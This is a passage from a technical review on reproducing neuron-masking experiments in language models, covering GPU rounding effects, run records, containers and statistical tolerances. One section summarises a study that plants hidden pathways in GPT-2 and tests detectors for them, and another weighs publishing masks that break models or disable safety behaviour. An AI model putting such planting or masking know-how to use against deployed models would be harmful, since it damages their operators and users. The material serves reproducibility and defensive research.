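Yuan and colleagues also ran AIME'24 with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the accuracy over 16 or 64 runs. In BF16, the first model's average accuracy had a standard deviation across six set-ups of 1.7 points with 16 runs per set-up and 0.4 points with 64. If every answer were a coin flip, chance alone could produce standard deviations of 2.3 and 1.1 points. A change of hardware therefore seems to affect generated answers no more than a change of seed would, and averaging over several runs reduces both effects.

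A degradation curve can mislead if its failure rule is too strict for the test. Suppose a study plots accuracy on AIME'24 and counts a 10-point fall as failure. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of 12.9 points. The second score would then be at least 10 points lower than the first more than a fifth of the time, even if the experimenter masked no neurons. On MATH500, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 1.5 points, so a 10-point fall would almost never happen by chance.

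No hardware effect in these studies comes close to the total collapse of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scored between 29% and 96% on Qin and colleagues' seven benchmarks before masking and zero on all of them afterward. Rounding is more likely to change the part of the curve before the collapse, where the model still works but masking has made its choices less certain. In the capital-of-France example above, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one neuron masked and 0.46 with two, which is closer to the point where a small change can alter the answer.

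Lu and colleagues' curves also depend on generated text, but that text consists of short picture descriptions generated in FP32. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that another GPU would rarely change such descriptions, as long as TF32 was off.

Newer studies show that a change in the prompt can easily look like a hardware effect. The chat template of the Llama 3.2 models normally includes the current date. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports that when a series of tests ran past midnight, the date change alone made outputs differ between GPUs for up to 37.6% of prompts that otherwise gave the same output. All the experiments reported in the paper therefore use a fixed date. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two of the models with the clearest collapse in Qin and colleagues' study, belong to this family.

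*Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) compares results from four H100s and four A100s for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. In one comparison, on a programming test, the batch size was 1 in some runs and 32 in others, so the authors say that the GPU alone can't account for the differences. A stable overall score can also hide unstable answers, which is the problem the title refers to. If one GPU gets the first 15 of 30 questions right and another gets the last 15 right, both score 50%.

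### Interventions found by training

Qin et al. and Lu et al. calculate their rankings directly, without training anything. Other experiments use training to find the change that has the desired effect on a model. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so a rounding difference in an early step can grow. Several solutions may also work about equally well, and rounding can determine which one the training finds.

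The best example is Liu and Chen's *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). They gave language models hidden pathways that stay inactive on ordinary test sentences but can become active when an experimenter changes the model's internal values. They made 1,500 such changes in each configuration, for example to switch the model's answer from "he" to "she". Some changes used directions in the model's internal vectors that they had found by training. They wanted to know which successful changes worked only because of a planted pathway, and whether various detection scores could identify these cases.

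They measured each detection score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Liu and Chen reran one configuration of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with the same code, settings and seed. The original run used a consumer GPU and the second an Nvidia H20:

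| Detection score | All changes: consumer GPU → H20 | Successful changes only: consumer GPU → H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of unusual values on the answer (Algorithm 1) | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.51 |
| Distance from normal values (Mahalanobis) | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| Effect of limiting later neurons to their normal range (HPC-L) | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.86 → 0.76 |

The two columns define positive cases differently. The results barely moved in the column for all changes, where a case is positive if a planted pathway supplied more than half of the decision. They moved by up to 0.21 in the column for successful changes, where a case is positive if the change would have failed without the pathway. On the H20, Algorithm 1 was no better than guessing.

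The cases had also changed. On the original GPU, 1,024 of the changes succeeded and 246 of those needed a planted pathway, compared with 853 and only 66 on the H20. With so few positives, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance could explain part of the smaller shifts but not the fall of 0.21.

The success rate of directions trained with the pathways present hardly changed, from 98.6% on the original GPU to 99.5% on the H20. A laboratory that compared only this rate would have concluded that the experiment reproduced well.

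Liu and Chen attribute the differences to the training and to a matrix calculation that finds the main directions in the data. When two directions are almost equally important, a tiny rounding difference can change which ones the calculation returns. The seed may also have produced different random numbers on the two GPUs, and the software versions may have differed. Low precision wasn't the cause, since their GPT-2 experiments used FP32. They now report only averages over many configurations.

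*When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026) reports an even larger difference, from a study of protein language models. The authors trained a small network, called a critic, to estimate how much information one quantity carries about another. For one critic, the original run gave a test score of −0.064 and an independent repeat gave +0.623. They then ran the same code, inputs and seed on an Nvidia V100 and an H100, with TF32 turned off. The V100 reproduced the first score to every recorded digit, and the H100 reproduced the second.

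Nobody recorded which GPUs the two original runs used, so the match suggests but doesn't prove that they ran on the same two types. If they did, a laboratory that repeated the run on only one type might never have noticed the problem. The machines also had different CPUs and memory, so the authors don't attribute the problem to the GPU alone. They tested only one critic with one seed, but the result still shows why a study that trains its mask or its ranking should repeat the training on a second machine.

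### Orders of addition chosen to do harm

Another way to judge the risk is to search for the worst possible rounding. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2025) does this for graph neural networks, which classify each item in a network by combining information from its neighbors. The usual software for these models relies on atomic additions.

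They trained 100 copies of a ten-layer model to classify scientific papers by topic, then tested each on 500 papers using an H100 in FP32. They compared four conditions:

- Repeatable routines, which always add in the same order.
- Ordinary routines, run 10,000 times. A paper counted as wrong if any of these runs misclassified it.
- An order of addition that they found by training, to cause as many errors as possible.
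- A second program running on the same GPU, which they tuned to disturb the order.

They also altered the inputs in several ways, some at random and some designed to cause errors. These are the average numbers of correct answers out of 500 for four of the 21 cases:

| Change to the input | Repeatable routines | Ordinary routines | Trained order | Second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 402 | 403 |
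| Random, size 0.001 | 405 | 405 | 405 | 405 |
| Random, size 0.1 | 402 | 402 | 383 | 389 |
| Targeted, size 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 298 | 303 |

Switching between repeatable and ordinary routines did not change the average in any of the 21 cases, even with 10,000 chances for each paper to go wrong. The trained order lowered the average in 13 cases, by at most 19 papers. The second program never lowered it by more than 13 papers.

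The abstract gives the largest effect as 4.6%, and the text links it to the targeted change of size 0.01, but this figure doesn't follow directly from the counts. The second program reduced the number of correct answers from 316 to 303, a fall of 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1% of the original number. The trained order reduced it from 316 to 298, a fall of 3.6 points, or 5.7%.

The trained order is a worst case because it assumes that any order of additions is possible and is optimized to cause errors, unlike the order on a real GPU. A language model's forward pass also usually contains no atomic additions, so these results don't apply directly to a masking experiment. But they support the view that ordinary rounding differences change only borderline cases, and that even the most harmful order has a limited effect on an average.

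A laboratory that repeats an experiment many times on one GPU may see only part of the variation that other orders of addition could produce. In a test on an H100 GPU, Shanmugavelu and colleagues added the same 1,000 products in different orders. The simulated orders changed the result by up to three billionths in either direction, but 1,000 real runs changed it by less than one billionth.

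## Released code, software versions and the run record

A second laboratory that gets a different degradation curve can attribute the difference to its GPU only if everything else was the same. A link to the original code rarely establishes that. The repository may have changed since publication, the installation script may fetch newer libraries than the original experiment used, and the list of masked neurons may be missing.

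*The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025), from FICS, a cybersecurity institute at the University of Florida, describes a scheme that classifies reruns by whether they keep or change each of four parts of an experiment (environment, method, data and analysis), which gives 16 combinations. Running the original code and masks on another GPU changes only the environment. Writing new code from a paper's description may also change the method without anyone noticing, so if the result differs, the cause is unclear.

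### Attempts to rerun published work

Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024), in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, tried to rerun VeriGauge, a toolkit for certified robustness (proofs that changing an input by less than a stated amount cannot alter a network's answer). The toolkit needed an old version of TensorFlow, which needed an old version of Python, and some of the listed packages could no longer be installed. After they fixed this, the toolkit couldn't use their RTX 4090 graphics card. They installed older CUDA software but kept the current driver, because the rest of the Windows machine depended on it.

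They then learned that the original authors had used a GTX 1080, and set up an older computer with that card. The program ran out of ordinary memory, and later tried to use 18.5 gigabytes of graphics memory on a card with 8. In the end they got 16 of the original tests to run, and compared five accuracy figures for recognizing handwritten digits (the column names are the toolkit's):

| | Clean | Adv1 | Cadv1 | Adv3 | Cadv3 |
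|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.05% | 98.00% | 96.89% | 83.27% | 35.87% |
| Rerun | 95.00% | 98.00% | 96.00% | 78.00% | 28.00% |

The last two gaps may only reflect a small sample, although Moulton and colleagues treat them as signs of poor reproducibility. All five rerun figures are whole percentages, as they would be if the rerun had used 100 images. In that case, the last figure has a standard error of about 4.8 points, and a gap of 7.9 points could be chance. A file with the answer for each image would settle the question.

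Larger studies suggest that such trouble is common. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined 744 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022 and found code for 298. They spent up to an hour getting each repository to work and up to ten hours training its model, and counted a result as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published figure. Of the 298 repositories, 56% didn't run and 20% (about 8% of all the papers) reproduced the published results. The time limits probably excluded some sound work, since a few of the models needed months of training.

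Only 17% of the repositories included a trained model, and 13% had a README file (the usual place for instructions) that contained only a title. One program printed "DONE!" when it finished but saved no results. Most neuron-masking studies avoid the problem of missing models because they test models that anyone can download, so a second team doesn't need to repeat any training.

A second study, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), covered 2,009 papers from four other conferences, 579 of which came with code or data. About 35% of these ran, and 51% still failed after an hour of debugging. Only 3.9% of the papers gave matching results, even though the tolerance was now 10%. The team also found 56 broken links, more than half of them in papers from the previous four years.

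Some conferences now have committees that test authors' code and award badges. IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, required the main results to hold within an allowed tolerance, not exact agreement, for its 2026 "Reproduced" badge. But a badge doesn't guarantee the code will keep working. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* tested 97 sets of materials that had earned the highest badge at one of two conferences, in either 2020 or a more recent year.

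*Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) reports on 97 sets of research artifacts. Twelve were missing or incomplete, and 23 needed special hardware or software. The researchers got 43 of the other 62 running within an hour, although only 23 were easy. Three sets that had worked when the committee tested them no longer worked four months later.

Data can disappear too. FICS cites a study of website cookies in which 14.9% of the original web addresses no longer worked. A masking study that links to its calibration images instead of storing copies could lose some of them the same way.

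AI agents have since made it practical to rerun papers in large numbers. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to use coding agents to check papers from ICML, a major machine-learning conference, one claim at a time. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 as fully reproduced.

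For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. Some of the conflicts may come from scaled-down tests, since the organizers offered only $20 of GPU credit each to the first 750 participants who asked. Each team published a logbook of its experiments, simplifications and failures, so others can look for the cause of a conflict.

A laboratory that has trouble rerunning an experiment should check whether other users have reported the same problem. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the problems people post on GitHub as evidence of what prevents reruns.

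### Broken attacks and robust models

Code that runs without errors can still carry out an attack badly. The best evidence comes from attacks that slightly change a picture so that a network misclassifies it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues summarize tests of 102 such attacks on nine networks, run with AttackBench, their software for comparing attacks under equal conditions.

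For each network, AttackBench plots accuracy under each attack against the size of the change to the picture. It also builds a best curve from the lowest accuracy any attack achieved at each size. An attack's optimality score depends on the area between its curve and the best one, and a score of 100% means the two coincide. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, the APGD attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues say such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of error function. A researcher who used only the second library could conclude that a network was far more robust than it is.

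The same approach would work for neuron rankings. The best curve would show the greatest damage from any ranking at each number of masked neurons. If one ranking did little harm to a model but another broke it, the first ranking was poor. Little harm from every ranking would be better evidence that the model is robust.

In 2022, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, described six faults that can make an attack fail and a weak model look robust. Each has a likely counterpart in masking experiments:

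| Fault in an attack on inputs | Counterpart in a masking experiment |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or undefined | Many neurons tie at zero in a gradient-based ranking |
| The model's error varies at random | Dropout is on during ranking |
| The program returns its last attempt, not its best | The results file keeps only the last number of neurons tested |
| The attack stops too soon | The search ends before the collapse point |
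| The attack works on a stand-in for the real model | The ranking comes from a quantized copy |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Masking every neuron does no damage |

Pintor and colleagues found the third fault in the four most widely used attack libraries. If an early attempt fooled the model and a later one didn't, these libraries returned the later one and counted the attack as a failure. Masking experiments could have the same fault when a model recovers. EfficientNet-B4 recovered after its eighth sign flip, and a program that kept only that result would have recorded the model as robust.

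The last row suggests a quick check. An attack with no limit on the change could replace the whole picture with one from another class, so it should always succeed. Masking every gate neuron in every layer switches off all the feed-forward parts and should ruin a language model. If the model still works, the hook is probably broken. Passing these checks doesn't prove that a model is robust, as Pintor and colleagues point out for their own tests, because a stronger attack may exist.

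### What containers fix

A container packages a program with its libraries and most of its operating system, so that the program finds the same software on every machine. It doesn't include the hardware or the driver:

| The container fixes | The host machine supplies |
|---|---|
| Python and its packages | GPU model and number of GPUs |
| CUDA libraries, including cuBLAS | GPU driver |
| Tokenizer and image-processing software | CPU, memory and the core of the operating system |
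| The experiment's code | Date and internet connection |

A run's results can depend on the date if a chat template includes it, and on the internet connection if the script downloads a model or dataset without naming a revision.

With a container, Moulton and colleagues would not have had to search for old Python packages, but they would still have needed a suitable driver and graphics card. They recommend containers but warn that they can't replace full documentation. In their 2025 study, Olszewski and colleagues ran all the code in containers, and about half of it still failed. When authors haven't supplied a container, a second team has to build one and can't restore package versions that nobody recorded.

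Authors should save the finished container as well as the recipe for building it, because a recipe that lists "PyTorch" without a version number installs whatever version is current when it is run. A container's name can also be reassigned to a newer build, so authors should identify the container by its digest, a code calculated from its contents.

Old containers complicate hardware comparisons because their libraries may not support newer GPUs. If the second laboratory has to update the libraries, it changes the software as well as the GPU. To separate the two effects, someone should also run the updated container on the original type of GPU. If the curve there stays the same, the update isn't the cause of the difference between the laboratories' results.

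Ballon describes a proposal for "living artifacts" that would make such updates easier to follow. The published version would stay unchanged, while other researchers maintain newer versions that link back to it.

### The run record

A run record lists everything that determined one run, in a form that a computer can read. The program should write it automatically, because people forget to update records that they keep by hand. This example describes a run that masks four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The values are invented, and the long codes are shortened:

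```yaml
code:
  commit: 4be19c7
  uncommitted_changes: false
  command: python mask.py --config run.yaml
weights:
  model: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct
  revision: 92f1a30
  sha256: 1c7e08d2
data:
  calibration_tokens_sha256: 77d0b6e1
  evaluation_tokens_sha256: e3a95c40
software:
  container_digest: 5fd2e871
  package_lock_sha256: 08bc4f19
machine:
  gpu: NVIDIA A100 80GB, whole card
  gpu_count: 1
  driver: "570.86"
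  cpu: AMD EPYC 7763
settings:
  number_format: float16
  tf32: false
  deterministic: true
  attention: eager
  batch_size: 32
  padded_length: 2048
ranking:
  seed: 42
  noise_sha256: b41f7a03
  ranked_list_sha256: 6a05d9c8
mask:
  vector: down_proj output
  tokens: all
  value: 0
  layers_counted_from: 0
  neurons: [[1, 400], [1, 1207], [2, 88], [14, 1630]]
results:
  token_scores_sha256: c2f86b5d
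```

SHA-256 is a standard way to calculate a hash, a fixed-length code that changes if even one bit of a file changes. Two laboratories can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file without sending it. The files should also be stored with the record, since nobody can recover a lost file from its hash.

| Field | Why it belongs in the record |
|---|---|
| Code commit | Identifies one exact version of the code. If the program also had unsaved edits, the commit points to code that never ran. |
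| Weight hash | Detects a changed or damaged download, even if the model's name is the same. |
| Data hashes | Cover the final token numbers, so they also detect a change of tokenizer or template. |
| Package lock file | Lists the exact version of every package, including those that other packages install. |
| Container digest | Identifies the system libraries, which a list of Python packages leaves out. |
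| Driver | Comes from the host machine, so the container can't fix it. |
| Processor and count | Should state whether the GPU was a whole card or a partition. |
| Batch size and padded length | Can change which routines the GPU uses. |
| Settings | Include precision modes that the number format doesn't reveal, such as TF32. |
| Seed and noise | The seed alone may give different noise on another machine. |
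| Mask | Needs the vector, layer, index, tokens and replacement value. |
| Token scores | Allow others to apply a different average or failure rule. |

A short function can then compare two records and list every field that differs:

```python
def differences(a, b, path=""):
    if isinstance(a, dict) and isinstance(b, dict):
        return [d for key in sorted(a.keys() | b.keys())
                for d in differences(a.get(key), b.get(key),
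                                     f"{path}/{key}")]
    return [] if a == b else [(path, a, b)]
```

If two runs give different token scores and the only other difference is the GPU, the GPU is the likely cause. If the driver and the CPU also differ, the laboratory knows which further comparisons to make.

A common format would also make studies easier to combine. *ReproDB* (2026) gathers the results of code evaluations from 13 security and computer-systems conferences. Its software has to extract these results from separate websites because the conferences publish them in inconsistent formats.

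### Good practice and remaining gaps

Liu and Chen, whose results changed when they moved an experiment to another GPU, save the result of every intervention to files and generate all their tables and figures from those files with a single script. They also save the parameters, model revision, software versions and file hashes for each configuration.

The items they list don't include the processor, which matters here because they ran their main GPT-2 configurations on both an Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti and an Apple laptop, and their appendix doesn't say which machine ran which. The appendix gives software versions for the later H20 runs (PyTorch 2.11 and CUDA 12.8) but not for the earlier machines. The saved files should therefore show whether the software changed along with the GPU.

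Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, study how changes inside a model affect its safety behavior. The paper's data manifest is a table listing the source, exact rows and purpose of each piece of data. It shows, for example, that one stage used the first 4,000 rows of a dataset and a later stage began at row 4,500, so the two didn't overlap. They also state which test prompts had already influenced their choice of model. Their public release includes the settings, dataset versions, seeds and job scripts. They recalculated one main score from the saved outputs, and every value agreed to within 0.001.

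A manifest for a masking study would list the calibration text, the text used to test for collapse and the text used for the final measurements.

Anyone planning to rerun Qin and colleagues' study should look for these files in their linked code first, because each would answer a question that the paper leaves open:

| File | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Masks, with the name of the vector | Did they mask inputs or outputs of the down-projection? |
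| Ranked lists with scores | How close was the fifth neuron to the fourth? |
| A separate mask for each calibration text | Did different texts lead to the same neurons? |
| Package versions and model revisions | Which tokenizer and attention routine did they use? |
| Perplexity for each evaluation text | Why does Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct have two baselines? |

### Whether to publish the masks

A mask that breaks a model could help an attacker damage a deployed copy of it. The attacker would still need a way to alter the model's weights or internal values, and anyone with full control could do damage without a mask. But an attacker who could make only a few changes would benefit from knowing where to make them. A mask may also work on several related models, as one did on two versions of Qwen2.5-72B.

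Withholding the list of masked neurons gives little protection once the method and weights are public, because ranking neurons takes little computation and an attacker who can run the model can make a new list. Without the original list, other researchers can't tell whether a failed rerun comes from the ranking or from the masking. Companies that run the model also need the list to check those neurons' weights for tampering.

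The case for publishing a mask seems stronger when the mask only destroys ordinary performance in a public model and the method is already public. If the method isn't public, or if the mask disables safety behavior, researchers could warn the developer first and share the file only with laboratories that want to check the result.

Researchers who withhold a mask can still publish its hash, so that others can later confirm that the file hasn't changed. They should first add a long random number to the file, because otherwise someone could identify a small mask by hashing every possible one. A model with 655,360 possible neurons has about 5 × 10^16 sets of three, few enough for someone with many GPUs to hash them all. Researchers should also explain why they are withholding the mask. In the 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues, about 90% of the papers that didn't release their data gave no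 reason.

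## What a standard protocol should fix, vary and report

A laboratory that reruns a masking experiment should change nothing if it wants to check the published numbers, but quite a lot if it wants to learn how far the finding holds outside the original laboratory. Researchers disagree about which kind of rerun a standard should require, but ranking and masking take so little compute that most studies can do both.

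### Sorting the settings

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack results from two studies makes sense only if both estimate the same quantity and measure it validly. The same applies to collapse points. A model's collapse point for one passage is a different quantity from its usual collapse point on English text, so a study should state which one it estimates.

That choice largely determines how to treat each setting. Researchers should fix whatever defines the quantity and vary whatever the claim is supposed to cover. They should report anything else that could affect the result, often because they can't control it. For a claim about a model in general, the settings sort like this:

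| Setting | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Fixed | Another revision is another model |
| Tokenizer, opening tokens and template | Fixed | They can change both the baseline and the ranking |
| Masked vector, token positions and replacement value | Fixed | They define the attack |
| Main ranking formula and tie rule | Fixed | Another formula produces another list |
| Number format, TF32 and attention routine | Fixed | Changing them along with the GPU would mix their effects |
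| Batch size and padded length | Fixed | Fixing them is easy and removes some rounding differences |
| Software versions | Fixed | An update can change image resizing or GPU routines |
| Evaluation text, main failure rule and search steps | Fixed | They define k* |
| Noise seed | Varied | The published list may depend on one draw |
| Calibration text or images | Varied | The claim covers more than one input |
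| Processor | Varied | Other laboratories will use different ones |
| Second ranking formula | Varied | A poor ranking makes a model look robust |
| Random control sets | Varied | One set may happen to include a critical neuron |
| Other failure thresholds | Varied | Recalculating k* from saved scores costs almost nothing |
| Driver, CPU and GPU partition | Reported | Researchers often can't choose them |
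| Total number of neurons | Reported | Readers need it to calculate shares |
| Undefined outputs | Reported | They can hide a collapse |
| Computing time | Reported | It helps others plan a rerun |

Repeating an experiment with many seeds or other varied settings doesn't correct a misleading measure, such as a benchmark that counts any extractable code as a success.

### The case for fixing everything

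In an exact rerun, any difference points to an error or an overlooked change. If many things change between runs, a small error can go unnoticed among the ordinary differences.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) found such an error while building *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for image classifiers that resist attack. Different versions of PyTorch and its image library changed the same model's ordinary accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of 5,000 pictures. They suspected that small changes in resizing caused the difference, and specified which version of each library to use.

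They would probably have missed the difference if they had drawn 5,000 new pictures for each test. For a model that is right about half the time, the standard error of accuracy on 5,000 pictures is 0.7 points, more than four times the difference they found.

### The case for varying

A result from a single configuration may not hold in others. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) trained models on five tasks, including image classification and language understanding. They varied one source of randomness at a time, using 200 seeds for each. The choice of data caused the most variance, usually more than twice as much as the models' random starting weights. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement claimed for a new method over the previous best.

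They also show that fixing a choice doesn't remove its effect. All the runs then share that effect, so averaging can't reduce it. If n runs each have variance V and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{V}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho V$$

If each run has variance V and any two runs have correlation ρ = 0.5, the variance of the mean is 0.55V for ten runs and still 0.50V for a thousand. Ten independent runs would give 0.1V. A masking study that ranks neurons with one passage and then measures perplexity on 1,000 others has the same problem. The result is precise for that ranking but gives no information about other rankings.

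In one set of tests, varying only the starting weights, which was the usual practice at the time, never gave more precision than two fully independent runs, however many seeds were used. Varying everything except hyperparameter tuning gave as much precision as 2 to 100 independent runs, depending on the task. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when the tuning was repeated for each run.

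This evidence comes from training, where a seed changes the model itself. Masking studies usually download a finished model, so a seed changes only the ranking, and its effect may be much smaller. The effect of the data also differs between models. The choice of photographs affected InstructBLIP's collapse point but not LLaVA's. Lu and colleagues published ten collapse points for InstructBLIP's gate neurons, one for each category of photograph. Their geometric mean was about 2,300, and a typical category differed from it by a factor of 1.9. Ten random samples of car photographs would differ less than these ten categories do, but a researcher can't know in advance whether their model's collapse point depends on the photographs.

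Fixing experimental conditions helps researchers find errors, while varying them shows how far a conclusion extends. A study can do each separately by starting with one exact reference run and then adding a small set of varied runs.

### The reference run and the hardware pair

For the reference run, the laboratory tests its hooks, saves the files in the run record and turns on deterministic settings. It then repeats the whole run on the same machine. The two results files should be identical. If they aren't, the laboratory should find out why before it varies anything.

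Next, it takes the saved mask to a second type of processor and measures the curve there without ranking the neurons again. Finally, it ranks the neurons on the second processor, using the same saved tokens and noise, and measures the curve for the new list. If the processors are A and B, the runs are:

| Run | Neurons ranked on | Performance measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A | A |
| Replay | A | B |
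| New ranking | B | B |

The reference and the replay mask the same neurons, so any difference between them is a measurement effect. The replay and the new ranking both measure performance on B, so any difference between them is a ranking effect. If P_AB is the perplexity when A ranks the neurons and B measures the damage, the two effects add up to the whole difference:

$$\ln\frac{P_{BB}}{P_{AA}}=\underbrace{\ln\frac{P_{AB}}{P_{AA}}}_{\text{measurement}}+\underbrace{\ln\frac{P_{BB}}{P_{AB}}}_{\text{ranking}}$$

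Without the replay, the laboratory would know only the left-hand side. If the two ranked lists match up to the largest number of neurons tested, the laboratory doesn't need to measure a separate curve for the new ranking, because that curve would repeat the replay.

### A worked example with tolerances

Suppose a model gives these perplexities (the numbers are invented):

| Neurons masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
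|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 12.00 | 12.60 | 14.10 | 19.00 | 26.0 | 9,000 | 9,400 |
| Replay | 12.01 | 12.61 | 14.12 | 19.04 | 26.1 | 9,060 | 9,450 |
| New ranking | 12.01 | 12.61 | 14.12 | 19.04 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 9,450 |

With a tenfold threshold, k* is 5 for both the reference and the replay, but 6 for the new ranking. The fifth and sixth neurons have swapped places on B.

A reasonable tolerance for the replay is a 2% difference in perplexity at every number of neurons masked. Rounding differences should fall within this limit, since the earlier estimate for a long text in BF16 was around 0.1%. The limit should still catch most mistakes in the settings, such as a forgotten BOS token. The largest difference between the first two rows is 0.7%, so the replay passes.

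The replay should also give the same k*, unless the reference curve passes very close to the threshold. The masked and unmasked perplexities could each be off by 2%, so their ratio could be off by about 4%. In the example, the ratio jumps from 2.2 to 750, so k* has to be exactly 5. On a shallow curve, the tolerance should be wider, at about eight neurons if each adds 0.5% to perplexity.

The tolerance for a new ranking should be set on the collapse point, k*, rather than on perplexity, because a single swap has made the two curves differ 337-fold at five neurons. The varied runs show how far k* normally moves. Suppose nine rankings on A, using different noise and texts, give a k* of 5 six times, 6 twice and 7 once. Changing the processor moved k* by one neuron, which would then be within the range that changing the noise or text produces.

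A second laboratory that uses its own noise and text could take the range from 5 to 7 as its tolerance. Even if its work were sound, its k* would fall outside the range of nine independent results up to 20% of the time. With 39 earlier results, that limit would be 5%. A k* of 8 would therefore be a reason to run more rankings, but not enough to reject the original study.

### Separating the sources of variation

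Let y be the logarithm of perplexity at some fixed number of masked neurons. A simple model treats it as an average plus separate effects of the seed, the calibration data and the hardware, with a residual for everything else. If these effects are independent, their variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}+\sigma^2_{\text{data}}+\sigma^2_{\text{hardware}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}$$

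These effects can interact. For example, a seed that gives two neurons nearly equal scores makes their ranking more sensitive to the processor. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the contributions they measured one at a time didn't simply add up. In this model, interactions are included in the residual.

Suppose a laboratory makes one run on each of two machines with the same seed and text. The seed and data effects cancel, and the expected squared difference is

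$$2\left(\sigma^2_{\text{hardware}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}\right)$$

This is one measurement of a sum, so it can't separate the two terms, and it gives no information about seeds or data. It also estimates the sum very imprecisely. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the combined standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate.

Repeating the comparison with several seeds helps a great deal. In this invented example, both machines use the same three seeds and one text:

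| Seed | y on A | y on B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.10 | 3.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 3.30 | 3.31 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.20 | 3.23 | 0.03 |

If one laboratory had used seed 1 on machine A and another seed 2 on machine B, they would have found a difference of 0.21 and might have attributed it to the hardware. When both machines use the same seed, the average difference is only 0.02.

The variances follow from the same table:

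- **Residual.** Half the variance of the three differences is 0.00005.
- **Hardware.** Half the square of the average difference, minus a third of the residual, is 0.00018.
- **Seed.** The variance of the three seed averages, minus half the residual, is 0.0095.

The seed accounts for about 98% of the total. The hardware figure comes from only two machines, so the laboratory should report the difference between their processors rather than a variance for hardware in general. Even testing five types of processor would leave the hardware standard deviation uncertain by about a third.

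The laboratory can vary the calibration data too by combining three seeds with three calibration texts on both processors. This takes 18 rankings, including the reference and the new ranking on B. The laboratory can vary the evaluation text without further runs by resampling passages from the saved token scores.

The same runs can show whether one model is more fragile than another. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest running both methods with the same seeds and data, counting how often one beats the other, and calling it better if it wins at least 75% of the time and chance is unlikely to explain the result. In their simulations, this test missed about 30% of real differences with 50 pairs of runs, while comparing single runs missed about 75%. With nine independent pairs, one model would have to collapse first in at least eight for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

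### What image attacks can teach

Research on attacks that alter pictures has had a common standard since 2020. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn on each picture until one succeeds. Users have no settings to tune, so they can't weaken it by choosing badly. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its rankings.

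The main objection is that a fixed set of attacks misses weaknesses specific to one defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues built such attacks against 13 published defenses and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although nearly all the papers proposing these defenses had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all 13, and the team concludes that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

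Because adaptive attacks can't be standardized, RobustBench limits which models it ranks and treats AutoAttack as a starting point. It excludes classifiers that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimization during each prediction, because standard attacks often fail on these even when the model isn't robust. It also invites researchers to submit stronger attacks, and lists the lowest known accuracy beside the AutoAttack result.

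The second column matters because an attack adapted to a model can change its rank. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, MeanSparse has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 44.78%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced its accuracy to 42.25%, which puts it behind a model with 42.66%.

AutoAttack also gives a warning when its one gradient-free attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, since that suggests the gradients are misleading. Croce and colleagues added this warning after testing a defense that Tramèr and colleagues had also broken. The defense's original paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.5%, and repeating the gradient-free attack from 30 starting points lowered it to 7.4%.

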